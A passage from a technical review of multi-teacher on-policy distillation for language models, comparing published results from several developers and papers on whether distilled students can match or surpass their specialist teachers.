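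That leaves seven benchmarks with a real specialist. The student beat the specialist on five of them, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. It scored slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified and much lower on BrowseComp, where it recovered only about a third of the specialist's gain. The web-search specialist was trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, which may have moved it further from the student. On average across the seven benchmarks, the student scored half a point below the best teacher for each. These results don't fully support Xiaomi's claim that MOPD preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain.

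For the same model, Ma and colleagues later published a table that includes only teachers trained by reinforcement learning. This table leaves out BrowseComp and adds IFBench, on which the student scored 66.7 and the teacher 68.9.

The five wins have several possible causes. Xiaomi found that its programming specialist also improved at mathematics and general reasoning. If skills transfer between subjects like this, the student could learn some mathematics from teachers of other subjects. The student also got information from outside its teachers, because Xiaomi by default adds an outcome reward to the advantage. Wins as small as 0.2 points on a contest with 30 questions may also be luck. The published results don't separate these causes.

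### Variations among developers

Xu counts four models whose developers reported using MOPD in 2026: MiMo-V2-Flash in January, GLM-5 in February, Nemotron-Cascade 2 in March and DeepSeek-V4 in April. Xu says each teacher is typically the strongest checkpoint for one ability. The developers differ in what they use distillation for and in how much of the teacher's output they use.

GLM-5's developers use distillation to guard against regression between training stages. In Zhang's description of this kind of recipe, a checkpoint from a previous stage can act as the teacher, so that the model keeps what it learned there as training continues. The teachers may then be earlier versions of the same model instead of a group of specialists trained in parallel.

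DeepSeek-V4's training compares the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. This avoids both the noise of scoring one sampled token and the correction needed for a short list, but it requires far more data. For a 10,000-token answer and a 100,000-token vocabulary, the teacher has to supply a billion probabilities, compared with 640,000 for Xiaomi's list of 64. DeepSeek appears to have changed its method within a year, since Ma and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2 as an example of fine-tuning on specialists' text.

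Nvidia's models show a similar change. Ma and colleagues cite the original Nemotron-Cascade as the example of sequential training, and Xu lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models that use MOPD. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia used an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covers, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The "self" rows in Xiaomi's table show the same safeguard.

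Other developers have kept the simpler method, supervised fine-tuning on text generated by the teachers. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and the Chinese model Step 3.5 Flash as users of this method, and Kimi K3 as another user of MOPD. Liang and colleagues complain that such industrial reports offer little analysis of why a recipe works, so a recipe's popularity is only weak evidence that it is the best one.

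### Does the student need to write the text?

Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University tested whether MOPD is worth the extra resources it requires. Starting from four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained specialists by reinforcement learning and merged them in two groupings. One combined mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other combined three tasks in which the model acts step by step: simulated household chores, simulated online shopping and database queries.

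The researchers compared four kinds of distillation. Two train the student on the teachers' text, with either the teachers' chosen tokens or their full probabilities as the target. In the third, the student writes each response but always continues from a recorded history of the teacher's earlier actions. In the fourth, MOPD, the student continues from its own earlier actions and their results. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each method.

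The table shows the percentage of the specialists' gains that the 8-billion-parameter student recovered. It also includes joint training and the best form of weight merging for reference.

| Method | Mixed subjects | Three agent tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on teachers' text | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| Teachers' text with soft labels | 97.3 | 97.6 |
| Student's responses, teachers' histories | 96.9 | 97.8 |
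| MOPD | 97.9 | 99.3 |
| Best weight merging | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Joint training | 102.3 | 100.3 |

The four kinds of distillation are practically tied, and most of the differences between them are smaller than the random variation between training runs. But MOPD used 383 hours of graphics processor time on the mixed subjects, compared with 26 for fine-tuning, and 416 hours on the agent tasks, compared with 18. Most of the time went into generating the student's answers. These totals exclude generating the teachers' text, which a developer has to do only once.

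Joint training slightly outperformed the specialists on both groupings. Its lead on the mixed subjects is within the variation between runs, but joint training led by a similar amount on both groupings with a 4-billion-parameter model. In Ma and colleagues' test, joint training fell well short of the specialists, so its disadvantages seem to depend on the models and subjects.

Two choices made fine-tuning competitive. The first was the learning rate, which alone changed its validation score by up to 11.3 points. Methods that use the teachers' text worked best at about five times the learning rate of methods that use the student's. Second, Xie and colleagues kept only the teachers' correct or successful answers. This raised the share of gains recovered by about seven points for fine-tuning but by less than two for MOPD, which needs the filter less because its student doesn't copy the teachers'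 text.

They then repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten fine-tuning. In the one that merged several specialists, the published scores were 31.2 for on-policy distillation and 25.7 for fine-tuning. With filtered text and a tuned learning rate, the scores became 32.6 and 32.1. The gap also shrank in the other three, which used a single larger teacher, but on-policy distillation still led by almost three points in two of them.

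Xie and colleagues didn't rerun the comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ma and colleagues don't mention filtering the teachers' text or tuning the learning rate for their fine-tuning baseline, so the baseline's score of 0.824 may well be too low. MOPD's one advantage in Xie and colleagues' tests was that it damaged abilities outside the teachers' subjects a little less than fine-tuning did. Averaged over the four models and two groupings, the loss was 2.5 points with MOPD and 3.6 with fine-tuning.

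### Specialists that have moved far from the student

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning changed the specialists only a little, which makes them easy to merge. Liang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, tested a harder case. They pretrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B further, then made six specialists from it, each through large-scale supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. These specialists ended up much less like the student.

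| Method | Share of specialists' average gain recovered (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on filtered teachers' text | 10.7 |
| Plain weight averaging | 24.1 |
| Teachers' text with soft labels | 24.2 |
| Plain MOPD | 30.0 |
| TIES, the best weight merging | 42.3 |
| IM-MOPD, the best earlier variant | 79.8 |
| Liang and colleagues' recipe | 97.0 |

(TIES keeps only each specialist's largest parameter changes and resolves those that conflict.)

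The plain method, which had come close to the specialists in other tests, now recovers less than a third of their gains. Liang and colleagues make four main changes to it:

- The student starts from the average of its own parameters and those of all six specialists. This average is a poor final model, but its predictions are closer to every specialist's, so it can make better use of their scores.
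- The student trains on questions that the specialist answers correctly and the student does not. Random questions lower the loss faster but teach less, because the two models already agree on most of them.
- Each teacher has the same weight in the loss. If the loss is an average over all tokens, teachers with long answers dominate. In this experiment, the agent tasks took about 5,400 tokens per answer and perception about 1,100, so with equal numbers of questions the first would count about five times as much.
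- A frozen copy of the averaged starting model acts as a seventh teacher, on questions that the original student could already answer. It keeps the student from drifting too far.

Removing the seventh teacher lowered recovery by about 30 points, as did averaging over all tokens. Starting from the original student instead of the average lowered it by 20 points.

After this training, the student was ahead of its specialists in perception, business understanding and domain reasoning, but well behind in general reasoning. A short second phase focused on general reasoning brought the student almost to the specialist's level there and raised its average, but it kept only its lead in perception, at 62.9 against 61.6. Its final average was 73.57, compared with 73.67 for the specialists. Here, the goal of matching every teacher conflicted with the goal of beating any of them.

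This test probably overstates the gap between MOPD and fine-tuning, because Liang and colleagues trained every baseline with the learning rate of their own on-policy method, and Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning works best at a rate about five times higher. The comparison with other on-policy methods is fairer. In a test with five specialists and an open 4-billion-parameter model, the recipe's lead over IM-MOPD was much smaller, 97.5% against 94.1%. Four of the six subjects in the main test also used internal benchmarks that outsiders can't check.

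### Specialists in image generation

Matching each question to its specialist also works for models that generate images. These models turn random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to change the picture. In *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) train students that need only a few steps.

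The student predicts one velocity $v_S$ for a long step and follows it. At intermediate points $x_\tau$ along the student's own path, the teacher predicts the velocity it would use there, $v_T(x_\tau)$, and training reduces the distance between the two:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_\tau\,\lVert v_S - v_T(x_\tau)\rVert$$

This corresponds to on-policy distillation in language models, because the teacher evaluates points the student reached by itself. During training, Zhang and colleagues also add a small network that lets the velocity vary within each step, and a term that pushes the student away from the teacher's weaker predictions.

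A single 4-step student, trained by specialised teachers that each supervised a different kind of training example, beat the 28-step base model on all six reported measures. The base model is a low standard here, comparable to a normalised score of 0 in the language experiments. The result shows that one fast student can learn useful skills from specialists, but it doesn't show that the student can surpass them.

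Some of the improvement over the base model may also come from the training method itself rather than from having several teachers. In the same work, a student trained on a single teacher, the image model FLUX.1-dev, beat that teacher on two benchmarks while using 4 steps instead of 50.

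## Can training push the student past its teachers?

Plain MOPD pulls the student's probabilities towards those of a teacher, so a student that learns perfectly ends up equal to its teachers. Several methods from 2026 aim to surpass the teachers. They differ mainly in where the extra ability is meant to come from.

### Continuing in the teacher's direction

Same-origin teachers start as copies of the student, so comparing a teacher with that starting model shows what reinforcement learning changed. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a student to make the same change and then go a little further. They call the method ExOPD, for on-policy distillation with reward extrapolation.

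Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives an answer $y$. Adding and subtracting $\log p_0$ in the ordinary loss changes nothing, but it splits the student's objective into two parts:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\left[\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_0(y)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_0)$$

The first part is a reward for answers that the teacher's training made more likely. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ordinary on-policy distillation weights them equally, while ExOPD multiplies the reward by a number $\lambda$. The best student then satisfies

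$$\log p_S = \log p_T + (\lambda - 1)\,(\log p_T - \log p_0) + \text{constant}$$

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. If $\lambda$ is 1, the target is the teacher itself. Between 0 and 1 it lies between the starting model and the teacher, and above 1 it lies beyond the teacher. In practice, the trainer adds $(\lambda-1)(\log p_T - \log p_0)$ to the advantage of each token, which means running the starting model on the student's text as well as the teacher.

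Suppose only two tokens are possible. The starting model gives the first a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.5. With $\lambda = 1.25$, the first token gets a weight of $0.5 \times (0.5/0.2)^{0.25} = 0.629$ and the second $0.5 \times (0.5/0.8)^{0.25} = 0.445$. After rescaling, the student's target for the first token is 0.59.

The rule amplifies the teacher's mistakes in the same way. If reinforcement learning accidentally raised a bad token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the student's target for that token is about 0.03 with $\lambda = 1.25$ and 0.09 with $\lambda = 1.5$. Yang and colleagues found that training became unstable and accuracy fell at 1.5, and they attributed this to tokens with excessively large ratios, like the 100-fold ratio here.

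In the simple models of weak teachers, extrapolation should help if the student has first filtered out most of the teacher's mistakes. In the earlier example, the teacher had learned 0.8 of a true component of size 1, plus 0.4 of a false one. Multiplying both by 1.25 corrects the true component but enlarges the false one, so the squared error rises from 0.20 to 0.25. If the student has already filtered out most of the false component by stopping early, the same multiplication cuts its error from 0.041 to about 0.001. But 1.25 works so well here only because it exactly undoes the teacher's shortfall on the true component, which nobody would know in advance.

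### What extrapolation gained

Yang and colleagues trained two teachers from Qwen3-4B, one on 57,000 maths problems and the other on 25,000 programming problems. They then distilled both into the original model. The table shows average accuracy on four maths contests and three programming benchmarks.

| | Maths | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for the subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
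| Fine-tuning on teachers' text | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Weight extrapolation | 45.0 | 62.6 |
| ExOPD, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 47.7 | 62.0 |

(Weight extrapolation averages the teachers' parameters and moves them further away from the student's, without any training.)

ExOPD produced the only student that beat both teachers on average. This student outscored the matching teacher on all seven benchmarks, and its lead over the best teacher was 1.7 points in maths and 0.8 in code. Weight extrapolation did better in code and took almost no compute, but it scored below the maths teacher.

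These leads are close to the size of the noise. The maths average covers about 120 problems with 32 attempts each, so random sampling alone gives the difference between two such averages a standard error (typical chance variation) of up to 1.1 points. For code, with four attempts per problem, the standard error is, by a rough estimate, up to 1.2 points, which is more than the lead. Results would vary further between training runs, and the published tables don't show that variation. Yang and colleagues also picked $\lambda = 1.25$ after comparing several values on the same benchmarks.

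ExOPD's advantage over ordinary distillation is more convincing. It scored higher on every benchmark in this experiment, and with a 30-billion-parameter teacher it led by 2.3 points for a small student and 2.7 for a larger one. It also made the students' answers longer, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Neither student came near the large teacher, which scored 59.7 in maths, while the better student scored 45.3.

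An undertrained teacher would be easy to beat, so Yang and colleagues gave the maths teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 46.0 to 46.9, while an ExOPD student of the original maths teacher reached 48.0 after 50 steps. But 100 extra steps were too few to rule out undertraining. When they trained both teachers for 1,200 steps, up from 500 for maths and 300 for code, the teachers scored 51.9 and 63.1, well above the ExOPD student of the original maths teacher.

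The ExOPD student of the stronger teachers scored 52.5 in maths and 64.4 in code. It led by 1.3 points in code but only 0.6 in maths. Extrapolation may therefore provide some of the gains that more reinforcement learning would have, and so add less once the teacher has finished improving. The extra ability ultimately comes from the checks on results used to train the teacher, which set the direction in which the student continues.

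### Rewarding correct results

A more direct way to add ability is to keep checking results while the student learns. In training MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi by default adds an outcome reward to the teacher's signal:

$$A_t = \log\frac{p_T(y_t)}{p_S(y_t)} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

The second term comes from ordinary reinforcement learning and is the same for every token in an answer. If the student finds a correct solution that has low probability under the teacher, the first term discourages it and the second encourages it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

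For a simplified version, in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best student can be calculated exactly:

$$p_S(y) \propto p_T(y)\, e^{\alpha R(y)}$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward. With $\alpha = 1$, a student whose teacher solves a problem 50% of the time would solve it 73% of the time. If the teacher solves it 10% of the time, the student would solve it 23% of the time. If the teacher never solves it, neither does the student. A language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a student that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will practically never earn the reward. Outcome rewards mostly make rare successes more common, so the student has to find a new solution at least occasionally to learn it.

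Comparing Xiaomi's student with the one that Ma and colleagues trained on Qwen3-30B-A3B does little to isolate the effect of the reward. The smaller student learned from the teachers' signal alone, but the two experiments also differ in model size, teachers and subjects.

### Checking the teachers' answers

A check can also be used to choose which teachers the student learns from. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Whoever Is Right*, point out that a specialist is better in its subject only on average. They trained three specialists from Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions in chemistry, materials science and physics, and each specialist answered all 1,953 training questions once. The specialist in the question's subject was right on 52.9% of them, and at least one of the three was right on 65.7%.

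Their method, MT-SDPO, extends a way of training a model on its own corrected predictions. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), as *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes it, the teacher is a version of the student that also reads feedback on the answer, such as an error message. MT-SDPO works as follows:

1. The student answers each question eight times, and a program compares the answers with the known one.
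2. If one attempt is correct, it becomes a worked example for the other attempts.
3. For each wrong attempt, the specialists that had answered the question correctly write short comments without stating the answer.
4. A slowly updated copy of the student reads the example and the comments, and calculates the next-token probabilities along the student's attempt.
5. The student learns to match these probabilities without reading either.

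The specialists therefore supply only comments, not probabilities. The table shows accuracy for five students, averaged over the three subjects. The second column uses the matching specialist in each subject. The last column is ordinary reinforcement learning with the same answer checker and no teachers.

| Student | Matching specialists | Student before distillation | MT-SDPO | Checker only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
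| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.7 | 52.4 | 49.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.2 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 67.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 54.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 | 46.7 |

The Qwen3-8B student beat the three specialists by 3.8 points. The checker matters, because when all three specialists commented on every wrong attempt, whether or not they had been right, accuracy fell to 60.6%, below the student's score before distillation. But training with the checker alone, without any teachers, did just as well on Qwen3-8B. Four of the five students beat the specialists when trained this way, compared with two when trained with MT-SDPO.

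On Qwen3-8B, only 5.6% of the student's attempts also came with a comment from a specialist, so most of the training signal came from the checker and the student's own correct attempts. MT-SDPO's clearest advantage was balance across subjects, with 5.3 points between its strongest and weakest, compared with 21.8 for reinforcement learning. Compared with the specialist, it scored 15 points higher in chemistry and 4.9 lower in physics.

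Each subject's test has only 79 questions, and scores changed a lot during training. With plain SDPO, average accuracy fell by more than seven points between steps 50 and 100. He and colleagues compared all methods at step 100 rather than at each method's best step, but a difference like that between 67.1 and 67.3 is still too small to be meaningful.

Whether such gains still count as distillation is partly a matter of definition. The teachers in MOPD also surpassed the student by training on checked results, so distilling from them already passes on information that came from a checker. If checking continues during the student's training, the student receives information its teachers never had, which the extended data-processing inequality allows. To show that the teachers helped the student surpass them, an experiment has to include a student trained with the checker alone. By this test,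 the teachers deserve little credit for the results of He and colleagues. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, too, joint reinforcement learning slightly outperformed the specialists without any distillation.

### Letting the teachers debate

Teachers can sometimes correct each other without a checker. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' *MAD-OPD* (2026), two teachers answer a question independently, then each reads both answers and writes a revised one. Each also states its confidence from 0 to 100. Both teachers then score the student's own answer token by token with the debate in their context, and the student learns from a weighted mixture of the two losses. For tasks with several steps, the teachers debate at every step.

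In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user writes on 6 October to plan a trip "next month from the 16th to the 30th". The 14-billion-parameter teacher chose October and calculated 14 days. The 8-billion-parameter teacher chose November but calculated 15 days. After reading each other's answers, both gave November and 14 days, which matched the reference answer. The student could therefore learn from a better answer than either teacher had given alone. Wang and colleagues say such complementary errors are common in their training data but give no count.

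Debate can combine two half-right answers, but it does not correct a mistake that both teachers make. Results got worse with a third round of debate, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the longer prompts.

They tested six combinations of teachers and students on five benchmarks, and in every combination their method had the highest average among the students. The table shows the combination with the most striking result, a student with 4 billion parameters and the two teachers from the example. The first three benchmarks test software function calls, customer service and everyday bookings, and the last two test programming.

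| | BFCL-v4 | Tau2-Bench | VitaBench | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-billion teacher | 28.9 | 30.1 | 17.2 | 20.9 | 63.6 |
| 14-billion teacher | 32.5 | 33.7 | 21.7 | 25.6 | 75.1 |
| Student of the larger teacher | 24.8 | 29.2 | 15.8 | 25.0 | 63.8 |
| Student of both, no debate | 25.7 | 29.1 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 60.6 |
| Student of both, with debate | 27.1 | 31.5 | 18.5 | 29.8 | 66.4 |

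The student beat the larger teacher on LiveCodeBench by 4.3 points, with less than a third as many parameters. Wang and colleagues present this as breaking the ceiling set by a single teacher. But in the other 29 pairings of a combination with a benchmark, the student's single-attempt accuracy did not exceed that of its best teacher. On MBPP+, the other programming benchmark, the same student trailed the larger teacher by 8.7 points.

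Wang and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench to choose the student's checkpoint, testing the student every five training steps and keeping the version with the highest score. The student's lead over its teacher is too large for random sampling to explain, since the scores average 16 runs that differ by less than a point. But this selection favours versions that happen to suit these problems, an advantage the teacher didn't have. All the students were selected the same way, so comparing them with each other is fairer, and in that comparison debate gave a clear gain in programming.

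The confidence weights probably contributed less than the 1.5 to 1.7 points that Wang and colleagues attribute to them, because the adjustments are so small. In the travel example, confidences of 95 and 90 become weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and even 100 and 0 would become only 0.73 and 0.27. Some of the gain may be variation between training runs.

### Turning the student into new teachers

A developer can also repeat the cycle, training new specialists from the distilled student. When Ma and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the student's normalised score reportedly rose from 0.937 after the first round to 0.986 after the second, while the new teachers reached 1.030.

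On this scale, the first teachers score 1, so the second student was still slightly behind them and further behind its own teachers. Reinforcement learning had added 0.093 to the first student's score, and the second distillation lost 0.044 of that. The remaining gain of 0.049 from the first student to the second is small in absolute terms. If it was spread evenly, it amounts to about half a point of accuracy in maths, a little over one point in following instructions, and four more of the 500 programming problems solved.

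In the simple models, a chain of students cannot recover what its first teacher failed to learn. Repeated rounds avoid this limit because each round of reinforcement learning adds new checked results. Starting the new teachers from the merged student may also help, because the new maths teacher then begins with what the first student learned about programming, and Xiaomi has found that training in programming can improve mathematics. To measure what repetition itself adds, a developer would have to compare it with giving the first teachers the same amount of extra reinforcement learning and distilling them once.

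### Has a student solved what every teacher fails?

Average scores are not enough to answer this question. Wang and colleagues come closest to answering it with their results on LiveCodeBench, where they also counted how many problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Their percentages correspond to 76 of 175 problems for the student, 58 for the larger teacher and 54 for the smaller one.

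The student must therefore have solved at least 18 problems that the larger teacher failed in all 16 attempts. But the two teachers together may have solved anywhere from 58 to 112 problems, depending on how much their successes overlap. If the overlap is small, they may have solved all 76 problems that the student did. A teacher may also be able to solve a problem that it failed 16 times, since a teacher that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 44% chance of failing all 16.

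Debate may not explain the student's wider coverage either. The student trained only by the larger teacher, without debate, solved 63 problems, more than its teacher did. Small students may produce more varied attempts, or they may have had some of these abilities before distillation.

In He and colleagues' experiment, no specialist correctly answered 34.3% of the training questions, which makes these a natural set of hard questions. By design, the student receives no specialist comments on them. Anything it learns there comes from the checker and its own lucky attempts, or carries over from other questions. He and colleagues don't report how the student did on these questions, and a specialist that failed its one attempt might have succeeded on another.

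Zhong and colleagues' experiment with household chores came closer, but it had only one teacher. A similar test with several teachers would start from problems that every teacher fails in many attempts, then compare the student, before and after distillation, with a student trained on the checker alone. Yang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per maths problem from each model, which may already provide much of the data for a first attempt.

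## What goes wrong when the teachers differ or disagree?

The best results with language models come from same-origin teachers. Merging many existing models would instead require teachers that different developers trained separately, on different data and sometimes with different vocabularies. Such teachers have worked much less well, and even same-origin teachers can interfere with one another.

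### A stronger teacher from outside

Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a foreign teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is much larger and better at maths. They kept their other two specialists, for instructions and programming, and left all other settings the same. The table gives their normalised scores (0 for the starting student, 1 for the original specialist). The scores for separate subjects are calculated from the published accuracies.

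| Maths teacher | Loss | Maths | Instructions | Programming | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same-origin specialist | Single token | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Same-origin specialist | Teacher's 64 likeliest tokens | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Single token | −0.15 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.600 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Teacher's 64 likeliest tokens | −5.3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −1.190 |

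The drop from 0.937 to 0.600 came entirely from maths, where the student ended up slightly worse than it had started. With the other loss, training collapsed after about 18 steps, and the student ended up solving fewer than 1% of the maths problems.

The likely cause is that the student's text is improbable under the foreign teacher. The average advantage is the negative of the KL divergence, so the student receives a net penalty with any teacher. The divergence was about 0.04 per token with the same-origin teacher and 0.19 with the foreign one, so the average penalty was about five times as large with the foreign teacher.

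Many of these penalties may have nothing to do with mistakes. Suppose the student starts half of its steps with "So", while the teacher gives "So" a probability of 2% and nearly always writes "Therefore". Each "So" then gives the student an advantage of $\log(0.02/0.5) = -3.2$. The student almost never writes "Therefore", so it is rarely rewarded for it, and most of the probability it takes from "So" goes to other words to which it already gives high probability. Ma and colleagues saw the student's entropy fall from 0.30 to 0.21 as its maths accuracy declined, which fits this explanation.

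They don't explain why the second loss did so much worse. One possible reason is that the single-token version caps the advantage, and they describe no such cap for the other. They also didn't retune the learning rate for the new teacher, and smaller steps might have prevented the collapse. However, the foreign teacher was still a Qwen3 model, from the same developer and generation as the student, and an unrelated teacher would probably differ more.

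Teachers that don't share their student's origin don't always do damage. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) used English maths problems to distil single teachers into students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The larger student learned from either Polaris-7B, which shares its origin, or Light-R1-14B, which doesn't. Light-R1 is clearly more accurate than Polaris, but its student was much weaker than Polaris's. Students that shared their teacher's origin came close to their teachers even on Chinese problems and on long ones that chain several problems together. Light-R1's student improved on ordinary problems but gained almost nothing on the long ones.

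The foreign teacher in this comparison differed in size as well as origin, as it was twice the student's size. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the foreign teacher was Polaris-7B, which had been the better teacher for the larger student. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) cites earlier work in which an overly strong teacher harmed a small student, so some of the effect may come from size.

### Matching hidden states

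Latent-MOPD gives the student a second signal in addition to the token probabilities. Fang, Hong and colleagues also train it to reproduce the teacher's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. The loss for one token is

$$\ell = \frac{\lambda}{d_T}\,\big\lVert \nu(g(z_S)) - \nu(z_T)\big\rVert^2$$

where $z_S$ and $z_T$ are the student's and teacher's hidden states, $\nu$ scales a list to length one, and $d_T$ is the length of the teacher's list. The 7-billion-parameter teachers use 3,584 numbers per token and the student 1,536, so a small trainable map $g$ converts one to the other.

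For these teachers, the method matches only the last layer, because the student's and teachers' middle layers turned out to be quite dissimilar, while the last layer feeds the next-token prediction in every model. The hidden-state loss starts at full weight and fades to zero over the first seven updates with each teacher, while the weight on the token loss rises to replace it.

The table shows the share of the gap between the starting student and the best-teacher envelope that each method's best variant closed.

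| Training signal | Same-origin teachers, 1.5 billion | Separately developed teachers, 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities only | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Hidden states only | 0.73 | −0.05 |
| Both | 1.05 | 0.27 |

Hidden states helped with both sets of teachers, but the student still closed only about a quarter of the gap with the separately developed ones. Size probably explains part of this, because the larger teachers set a much higher envelope. On the 2024 AIME, for example, the envelope was 64.4%, and the student rose from 29.2% to 42.9%. Training also lasted only 62 updates, and the student was still improving on a separate maths test when it ended. The teachers came from different developers, but all of them were built on Qwen models with the same number of layers as the student. Fang, Hong and colleagues call them "cross-family" because of their size and later training.

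### One teacher that sees and one that only reads

*H-OPD* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a student to answer questions about pictures, using one teacher that reads images and text and another that reads only text. The first teacher writes a description of each picture so that the text-only teacher can follow the question. At every token of the student's answer, the method mixes the two teachers' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident teacher.

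Learning from an image teacher and a text teacher raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average over 11 benchmarks from 59.1 to 61.7. The image teacher, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 62.1, and the student reached 60.9 when it learned from that teacher alone. The student beat the image teacher on five benchmarks, all in mathematics or logic, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. With the same two teachers, a 2-billion-parameter student rose from 48.1 to 54.6. The larger student closed 87% of the gap to the image teacher, and the smaller one closed 46%. Yin and colleagues give no scores for the text teacher, so the best-teacher envelope is unknown.

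H-OPD shows that different teachers can complement each other within a single answer. But all its models are from the Qwen3 series, so it provides little evidence about combining models from different developers.

### Different vocabularies

Scoring an answer token by token works only if the student and teacher share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One model might split the number 8135 into four tokens, one per digit, while another splits it into "813" and "5". The second model's split has no separate token for the "1", so the two models' probabilities can't be compared at that position.

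A trainer can still compare the models wherever both end a token at the same character, because the probability of a stretch of text is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the student writes a four-digit number as four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the teacher splits the same number into two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. The products are about 0.36 and 0.54, so the advantage for the whole number is $\log(0.54/0.36)$, or about 0.4. From this, the trainer can't tell which of the four digits should get the credit, or what probabilities the teacher would give to other numbers the student could have written.

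FuseLLM (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to fuse language models from different makers. It had to match up tokens from the models' different vocabularies before it could merge their next-token probabilities on existing text into one model.

Models also differ in how they format requests to outside tools. Qwen models begin these requests with a special token, while Llama models write them as ordinary structured text that starts with a brace and a quotation mark. A Llama teacher doesn't have Qwen's special token in its vocabulary, so it couldn't score a Qwen student's decision to use a tool.

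Fine-tuning the student on the teachers' written answers avoids the tokenizer problem, since the student can process the text with its own tokenizer. This is probably the most practical way to distill dozens of unrelated models. It has the usual drawbacks of off-policy distillation, and the student may also learn a confusing mixture of formats.

### Influence that spreads beyond a teacher's subject

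Li, Kong and colleagues found that sending each question to the teacher for its subject doesn't keep the teachers from interfering with one another. When a same-origin teacher scored only answers to maths questions, the student also improved at programming and approached the teacher's level there. Training on programming or science questions likewise improved the student's maths.

They explain this by suggesting that the student learns a way of reasoning rather than particular answers, and that this affects its work in other subjects. In one test, they trained students on three sets of 25,000 maths problems: problems the teacher had solved in all four attempts, problems it had never solved, and a random selection. Students reached nearly the same accuracy with all three. *Verify Before You Distill* uses a teacher's scores on a question only after checking that the teacher can solve it. The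 test raises the question of whether this check is needed, though it may still matter when several teachers are available and some are much better than others.

A teacher's influence can harm the student in subjects outside the teacher's specialty. JustRL, a maths teacher, was worse at science than the student, and distilling from it lowered the student's science score below its starting point, whether the training questions were about science or maths. Li, Kong and colleagues describe a "seesaw" when there are several teachers, in which changing each teacher's share of the questions pulls the student towards some specialists and away from others.

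Teachers unrelated to the student had a narrower effect, mostly limited to the subject of the training questions. This may be why Ma and colleagues' student model kept its programming ability while its maths ability collapsed. So the teachers that pass on their abilities best are also the ones whose effects are hardest to confine to one subject.

Some abilities seem to depend on their own teacher. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned four tasks from four teachers, each with a prompt trained for its task. Removing a teacher and its training data lowered the student's score on that teacher's task by 41.2 points for tool use, 21.0 for science and 20.0 for biology, but only 6.2 for mathematics. The student could apparently recover much of its maths from pretraining with help from the other tasks, but it needed the right teacher for knowledge and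 formats.

How trainers group questions into batches also matters. In one experiment by Fang, Hong and colleagues, the student learned only from the hidden states of all layers, and each question went to the right teacher. When every update used questions from one subject, accuracy on a maths test rose from 84.1% to 91.7%. When updates mixed subjects, accuracy fell to 9.8% by the 30th update and recovered only to 43.2% by the end. The setting was deliberately extreme, and mixed batches are common in ordinary MOPD.

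*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) tries to remove the conflicts. The other teachers also score the student's answer, and tokens on which they conflict with the assigned teacher count for less. The method also uses a gradient projection to reduce conflicts between the updates. In its usual form, a projection removes the part of one update that points against another. For example, if one update is $(3, 1)$ and the other is $(-1, 1)$, the first becomes $(2, 2)$, which no longer opposes the second. The method gave the best average among the distilled students across mathematics, medicine and programming, the only subjects on which it has been tried. The extra scoring and gradient calculations already add computation to training with three teachers, which form three pairs, and thirty teachers would form 435.

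### A correction that never arrives

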